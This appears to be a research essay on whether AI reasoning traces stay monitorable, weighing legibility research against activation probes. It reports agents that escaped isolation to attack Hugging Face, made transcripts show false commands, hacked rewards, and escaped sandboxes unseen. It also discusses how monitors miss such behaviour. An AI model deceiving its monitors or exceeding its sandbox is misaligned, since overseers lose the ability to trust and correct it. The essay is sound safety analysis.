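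One commenter objected that the argument covers only agents that people build from readable steps. The commenter expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks and predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make little difference to performance, and that agents trained this way would still take steps that people could at least superficially understand.

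Christiano's first forecast was wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that outcome-based RL raised the R1-Zero model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. His second forecast held up well for the reasoning models of 2025, but GPT-6 Astra can leave out many of the steps. His argument now applies best to the choice between improving a model's written reasoning and improving what it can do without writing, a choice he wasn't discussing.

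### What readable reasoning costs

If a method makes reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse, a developer interested only in performance won't use it. A small loss in performance is therefore good evidence that the method is differential.

R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese in the same CoT. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

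$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the CoT}}$$

A CoT with 180 English words out of 200 would add 0.9 to the total reward. DeepSeek tested this language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model mixed languages more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics accuracy was about the same, and coding accuracy was slightly lower.

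DeepSeek accepted this drawback because people prefer text they can read. The safety gain is probably small too, because a monitor that knows both languages can read a mixture of them, and a model can write a misleading CoT entirely in English. This reward is probably orthogonal, in Google DeepMind's framework, to the reward for correct answers, since a model can describe the same computation in either language.

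DeepSeek also had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational first-person style, then gave these rewrites to a model as examples so that it could produce more. An early version of R1, trained on a few thousand of these texts, scored only 59% on AIME. After further training, R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, so the readable style didn't prevent strong performance in mathematics. DeepSeek says it chose the style mainly to improve user experience, and admits that such vivid reasoning may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

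The final round of training also included a safety reward that judged the reasoning along with the answer. This put direct optimization pressure on the reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't report how it affected monitorability. Work that makes reasoning pleasant to read can therefore accompany training that makes it less revealing.

Other methods require more computing time. When Anwar and colleagues trained undamaged models to write more informative reasoning, the CoTs grew longer, roughly doubling in length on a set of ethical questions. The extra computing time makes spillover unlikely, but it also gives companies a reason not to adopt the method.

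### How safety work makes models more capable

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His first example is spillover from safety research to capabilities, since reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and became essential to early AI assistants. In his second example, capability work advanced safety, because teaching models to reason made CoT monitoring possible.

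The clearest measurement of spillover from work on legible reasoning comes from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a checker, a model that scores another model's solutions. One checker learned from final answers, and the other from about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

One of their problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A correct solution expands $5x = 2(3x - 7)$ to $5x = 6x - 14$, so the answer is 14. Suppose a model instead writes $5x = 6x - 7$ and answers 7. Grading only the final answer would show that the solution is wrong, while grading each step would also show where it went wrong.

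The step checker estimates the probability $p_t$ that each step is correct and multiplies them:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

A five-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores about 0.90. If one step gets 0.1 instead, the score falls to about 0.09. The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution that the step checker scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the method among ways to make existing models more capable, and puts the gain over the final-answer checker at about 8%. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step checker was right 72.9% of the time and the final-answer checker 63.8%.

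The two large checkers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical sets of solutions. Grading the steps still worked clearly better. The researchers called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, and hoped it would encourage developers to use the method.

Better performance can therefore help a safety method spread. But the experiment didn't include training the solver on the checker's scores, so it doesn't show how that would affect the solver's reasoning. A step can also be correct without being faithful.

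Developers used this work less than its results suggested they might. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards and dropped them because steps are hard to define outside mathematics, models judge them unreliably, and the model being trained learns to exploit the checker. DeepSeek's large gains came from rewarding outcomes. Step checkers remain useful for choosing among finished answers, as DeepSeek acknowledged. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites Lightman and colleagues in support of a checker that checks the arithmetic and sources in answers about financial reports.

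A developer who reads a model's reasoning can find out that it is earning reward by cheating, for example with a fake library, and fix the task. The model then has to learn programming to earn the reward, so the fix makes it more capable as well as more honest.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained a model with a flawed reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. In training R1, DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final round. A test score was enough to reveal the problem with the flawed reward. Readable reasoning helps more with faults that don't show up in scores, such as when a model has learned to trick the tests for a programming task.

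Monitoring may also speed up progress less directly. If AI progress is increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring, as Pachocki expects, better monitors will let developers move faster. That is how a safety rule should work when the confidence is justified, but a monitor that misses important problems would speed up development without making it safer.

Other developers can train their own models on published reasoning, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's responses, about 600,000 of them to reasoning problems. It also trained a model the same size as one of these using only RL, for more than 10,000 steps.

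| Test | 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL | 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek estimates that the computing time to create the training data cost $10,000, which excludes the cost of developing R1. Even a copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score.

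Distillation mainly helps trailing companies catch up. DeepSeek concludes that advancing beyond the current frontier may still take stronger pretrained models and more RL. But if rivals can catch up cheaply, a leading company has less time to work on safety before they do.

It isn't clear that legibility makes reasoning more useful for distillation. DeepSeek discarded responses that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read, but it doesn't report whether a model would have learned less from them. Small models trained by Puduppully and colleagues learned useful computation even from partly scrambled solutions. A rival may therefore benefit from access to the reasoning whether or not a person can follow it.

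A company can keep reasoning legible and still restrict access to it, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. Pachocki says that preventing distillation was a secondary reason for the restriction. Letting a few approved evaluators see the reasoning would allow outside checks without giving rivals hundreds of thousands of examples to distill from.

Developers can also use some published findings about monitorability to make models more efficient. For example, Scalena and colleagues' work on how early models settle on an answer also showed how much a developer could shorten the reasoning. Engineers may likewise see the effect of extra layers on no-CoT capability as a reason to add layers, even if safety researchers see it as a warning.

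Anwar and colleagues provide a more direct example. They repaired a model whose reasoning had been shortened, and the repaired model kept most of the reduction in tokens. A developer who had avoided shortening its model's reasoning because that made monitoring harder could now shorten it and restore some of the lost monitorability. However, the shortening had also made the model much less accurate on competition mathematics.

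The leading companies probably learn little from such papers, because they already pay for every token their models write and have a strong reason to look for savings. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Kimi team on the same kind of compression. Smaller developers, who can run fewer experiments of their own, may learn more.

### Five kinds of research

Some kinds of legibility research advance capabilities much more than others, so a single verdict on all of it would be misleading. The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

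| Research | Safety gain | Spillover | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Moderate, if scores affect decisions | Low | Mostly outsiders |
| Finding causes | High where developers can remove the cause | Low for faulty training, high for efficiency | Any developer who reads the findings |
| Monitors | High while the reasoning remains informative | Moderate | First the developer, then users and the public |
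| Training for legibility | Uncertain | From negative to moderate | Developers and users |
| Architectural restraint | Potentially the highest | Negative for a company that holds back | The public, and rivals that don't hold back |

Christiano's 2023 post was mainly about measurement. He guessed that publishing information about what models can do brings 5 to 10 times as much benefit as harm. Developers already have a good sense of their own models, so outsiders learn the most from publication. The same reasoning applies to monitorability scores, which give competitors even less to copy. The no-CoT time horizon is a partial exception, because rivals can infer from a sudden rise that a company has found a better way to pretrain or build its models.

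Research on causes varies in how much it could advance capabilities. If a developer discovers that its grader has been reading the CoT, or filters out training documents about monitoring as Haskins and colleagues' results might suggest, the model doesn't become noticeably better at mathematics. A study of how many layers a model needs to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is much closer to capability research. Researchers could publish the effect on monitoring and leave out the details of how to train the more efficient model.

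How much a monitor advances capabilities depends on what it detects. A monitor that detects mistakes can also pick the best of many answers, as Lightman and colleagues' checker did. Sabotage monitors have fewer commercial uses, although a developer can still use them to find faulty rewards. Safety funders therefore have more reason to pay for sabotage monitors, since companies will build mistake detectors for themselves.

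Training for legibility can make a model better or worse at its tasks, depending on what the developer rewards. Rewarding correct steps might improve performance, while a reward for consistent language slightly reduced R1's performance, and Anwar and colleagues' reward for informative text made the reasoning longer. A method that makes models worse does little to advance capabilities, but it will be used only if a rule requires it or a developer is committed to it. Companies will adopt a method that makes models better without outside help, so outside funding for it matters mainly before they have noticed it.

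Architectural restraint does the most to preserve models' need to write their reasoning down, and a company that practises it gives up capability. The research behind it can still advance capabilities elsewhere. From a careful comparison of looped and ordinary transformers, regulators would learn how much looping reduces monitorability, and every other company would learn how much it improves performance. Tools for verifying a model's opaque depth avoid this problem because they don't show anyone how to build a better model.

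### How to measure the spillover

Experiments so far usually test one side of the trade-off thoroughly and the other only briefly, if at all. DeepSeek measured the language reward's effect on accuracy but not whether a monitor caught more misbehaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three ways of training models for monitorability, using two versions of g-mean² to score the results. It covers three models, three monitors and 12 kinds of task.

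Researchers could run a fuller test by training copies of the same model from the same checkpoint with equal compute. Some would get ordinary RL, and the others would also get a reward for legibility or informativeness. The researchers would then measure monitorability and general capability on unfamiliar tasks, both at the models' natural reasoning lengths and with equal numbers of tokens. Each version would need several training runs, because a difference as small as R1's drop in coding performance could be due to chance.

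Researchers could test how much readable reasoning helps developers improve their rewards by planting loopholes in a set of programming tasks. One team would look for and fix the loopholes using the model's reasoning and actions, and another would use only the actions. The researchers would then train new models on each team's repaired tasks. The difference in the models' honest programming ability would measure the spillover into capabilities, and the difference in how often they cheated would measure the safety gain.

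A third experiment could test what makes reasoning useful to a rival. Researchers would train identical small models on either a larger model's raw reasoning, a paraphrase, a short summary or a scrambled version. If models learned almost as much from the summary as from the raw text, publishing only summaries would do little to prevent distillation. If they learned much less, companies could publish summaries without helping rivals much, but outsiders would still need the raw text to check the summaries' accuracy.

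The influence of published findings is the hardest to measure. Engineers may cite a paper that didn't change what they built, and companies rarely disclose where their efficiency gains come from. Before a paper is published, researchers could ask engineers at several companies whether they already know its main result and would use it. The answers would be imperfect, but they would help distinguish findings that speed up development from those that only tell the public what developers already know.

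## Is monitorability worth preserving if it will not last?

Hardly anyone expects chain-of-thought monitoring to work forever. Korbak and colleagues called it fragile while it was still working well. After Astra's results, researchers who all wanted monitorable models publicly disagreed about how important it is to keep the reasoning text readable.

### The exchange of September 2026

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on social media that the chain of thought was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He thought past efforts to protect it had been worthwhile. But he saw no sense in insisting on principle that the text stay legible to people, and he expected any strategy built on that requirement to fail eventually.

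Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a tool early if it is useful in the meantime and nothing can replace it. Achiam answered with a more basic objection. He could hardly imagine a worse strategy than coordinating everyone around something so brittle, and called it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety". Shavit disagreed, pointing to research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far people can rely on the chain of thought.

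Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, sided with Achiam but stressed that this was not the view of OpenAI's alignment team. roon argued that readable reasoning is at best a by-product of current training methods and will break at some point, though not yet, so developers should preserve monitorability by whatever means work. roon also predicted that within a year, monitoring a model's activations would work at least as well as monitoring its reasoning.

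Ryan Greenblatt did not expect such methods to work well that soon. He noted that they could also outperform CoT monitors only because the text had become nearly useless, which would not be reassuring. He also disliked the idea of relying on one AI to decode another's activations.

Neel Nanda disagreed with roon, even though he works on reading activations at Google DeepMind. He called the CoT the best current tool for both safety and interpretability, and said losing it would be a major tragedy. He was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he was worried about a gradual slide towards many loops.

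Nobody in this exchange proposed giving up readable reasoning now. The practical disagreement is about whether companies should jointly commit to protecting it, which would mean losing some capability, and how much they should rely on it while it lasts.

### What the text revealed about the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence of monitorability's present value comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of a mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to share messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

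*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and Greenblatt learned during a six-day investigation at OpenAI. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. An investigator who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were stealing answers. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong includes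 the reasoning of one agent that judged the attack malicious and did not join.

The reasoning was especially useful because the record of actions was partly false. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of transcripts, always on a small scale. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. Greenblatt argued that agents able to reason at length in their activations could have used the same trick to build an elaborate false story.

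It is harder to say how much the investigators would have missed without the CoTs. The agents' messages also revealed a good deal about the plan. The safety researcher Alex Mallen doubted that the team could have uncovered even half as much without the reasoning, but nobody has tested this by repeating the analysis without it. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so outsiders can check little of their interpretation.

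### Can reading more make a monitor worse?

When AISI let GPT-6.2 Astra read the full reasoning as well as the actions, missed violations rose from 19% to 51%, which seems to show that reasoning text can make monitoring worse. In September, Brodsky (2026) had reported research in which monitoring failed when the reasoning was the main clue, in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

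But this is a single, unexplained result from a simulation. Exame also mentions tests presented at ICML in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitoring actions alone had missed.

Even if the figure is right, a developer can avoid most of the harm. It can keep the monitor that reads only actions, add a second that reads everything, and investigate whenever either one raises an alarm. On the violations AISI tested, the pair would miss at most 19%, because a violation gets through only if both monitors miss it. If the two monitors had no misses in common, the pair would catch every violation. The developer would get more false alarms, but an innocent explanation in the reasoning could no longer cancel an alarm about the actions.

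Monitoring only a model's actions is also becoming riskier. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes occurred in at most about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

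### Monitors that read activations

The simplest alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, then find weights that separate the two. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the model, the probe's estimate of the probability of deception is

$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Running a probe takes very little computation. It can also work when the model writes no reasoning at all, which is where CoT monitoring is weakest. In the obfuscation experiments with small open models, such classifiers still caught most hacks after the text had stopped revealing them.

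But a probe learns from examples, and real deception may look different from them. *Rogue AI agents* reports that probes did well in AISI's early work on sandbagging, while a monitor that read only the model's text did worse as the tasks got harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

More ambitious methods try to work out what the activations mean. For a while, many researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components, each meant to stand for one recognisable concept. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a 2025 conversation between Nanda and Clymer, Nanda agreed that his team had "basically" given up on them.

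A probe's alarm is also harder to act on. A probe might output a 93% probability of deception without indicating what the deception is about, whereas an investigator who reads "We could craft a fake log" in a chain of thought can start by checking the logs. Non-specialists can understand that sentence too, which matters if a developer has to convince a board or a government to stop a deployment.

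### What the disagreement turns on

AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself, according to 凤凰网科技. But the chain of thought is unlikely to become useless for every purpose at once. Recent models still struggle to keep specified content out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, and AISI expects monitoring to remain useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. Monitoring could therefore stop catching sandbagging on short questions well before it stops catching plans that take days. If roon's forecast of a replacement within a year is correct, how long the chain of thought stays useful would matter less.

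**Will anyone use the time to build replacements?** Readable reasoning could help researchers build them. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, researchers can label the activations at that moment and use them to train or test a probe. That gets harder once models stop writing such things down. But a monitor that works well enough may make replacements seem less urgent. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it was investigating activation monitoring but was uncertain whether its efforts would preserve confidence in monitoring as models improved.

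Researchers can also prepare for the loss of monitorability without hastening it. In a reply to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a researcher who designs safeguards against misaligned models wrote that CoT monitoring might well not work on the models that most need it. Nearly all of their group's research had therefore assumed that CoT monitoring was unavailable.

Achiam's worry that relying on chain-of-thought text breeds false confidence is well founded for a developer that only counts alarms. Suppose agents misbehave 10 times in a month and a monitor catches 90% of the cases. The developer sees nine and misses one. If the agents later misbehave 20 times and the monitor catches 45%, the developer still sees nine but misses 11.

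Shavit's answer is to measure the share that the monitor catches, and OpenAI's tests did reveal Astra's decline before its release. This works well as long as models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. In one of AISI's tests, however, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Taylor, the first author of AISI's December report, had written in a personal note in May that monitors could usually catch deliberate misbehaviour, but that this might be the easy stage.

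### When is an extra year worth more?

An invented example shows how these questions affect the choice between two uses of the same money and staff. Suppose agents attempt 100 serious violations each year, and the developer catches this many:

- 60 with actions alone
- 80 with actions and activations
- 85 with actions and reasoning
- 90 with all three.

Without extra work, the model's reasoning is useful for monitoring only in year one, and activation monitors are not ready until the start of year four. In years two and three, the developer can monitor only the model's actions.

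A project to preserve monitorability has a 60% chance of keeping the reasoning useful through year two. It would then catch 25 more violations, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 25 = 15. The same effort spent on activation monitors would make them ready half a year earlier and catch 0.5 × 20 = 10 more. In general, preservation is the better choice if

$$p \, g_R > s \, g_A,$$

where $p$ is the chance that it works for a year, $g_R$ the extra violations the reasoning catches in that year, $s$ the number of years by which direct work speeds up the replacement, and $g_A$ the extra violations the replacement catches per year. With these numbers, direct work wins if it saves more than nine months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

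| Assumption | Gain from preserving reasoning | Gain from activation work |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | 10 |
| Activation work saves a full year | 15 | 20 |
| Reasoning adds only 10 catches a year | 6 | 10 |
| If preservation fails, nobody notices, and relaxed checks let 15 more violations through | 9 | 10 |
| If preservation works, the readable text also speeds up the replacement by three months | 18 | 10 |
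| Activation monitors are ready by year two anyway | 6 | 2.5 |

False confidence is enough to reverse the result, even though the project still has a positive expected gain. If roon's forecast is right, preservation is still the better choice in this example, because two different kinds of monitor catch more than one does, but its advantage is smaller.

The table leaves out the possibility that activation work has lasting benefits. If the work also helped the eventual monitors catch 82 violations a year instead of 80, its total would rise by 20 over ten years, putting it well ahead. But catching a violation in year two may matter more than catching one in year ten, if an early failure could be serious enough to prevent recovery. Preservation also keeps an option open, because companies can expand work on probes later, whereas Mallen expects that once agents reason and communicate in activations,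 going back to natural language would be very expensive.

The two projects need partly different resources. A joint commitment on architecture mainly needs executives, lawyers and outside auditors, while better probes need interpretability researchers and access to model activations. A funder with one grant or a safety team with a fixed allowance of computing time faces the trade-off most directly. The most useful thing for them to estimate is how many months of progress on activation monitors that grant or computing time would produce.
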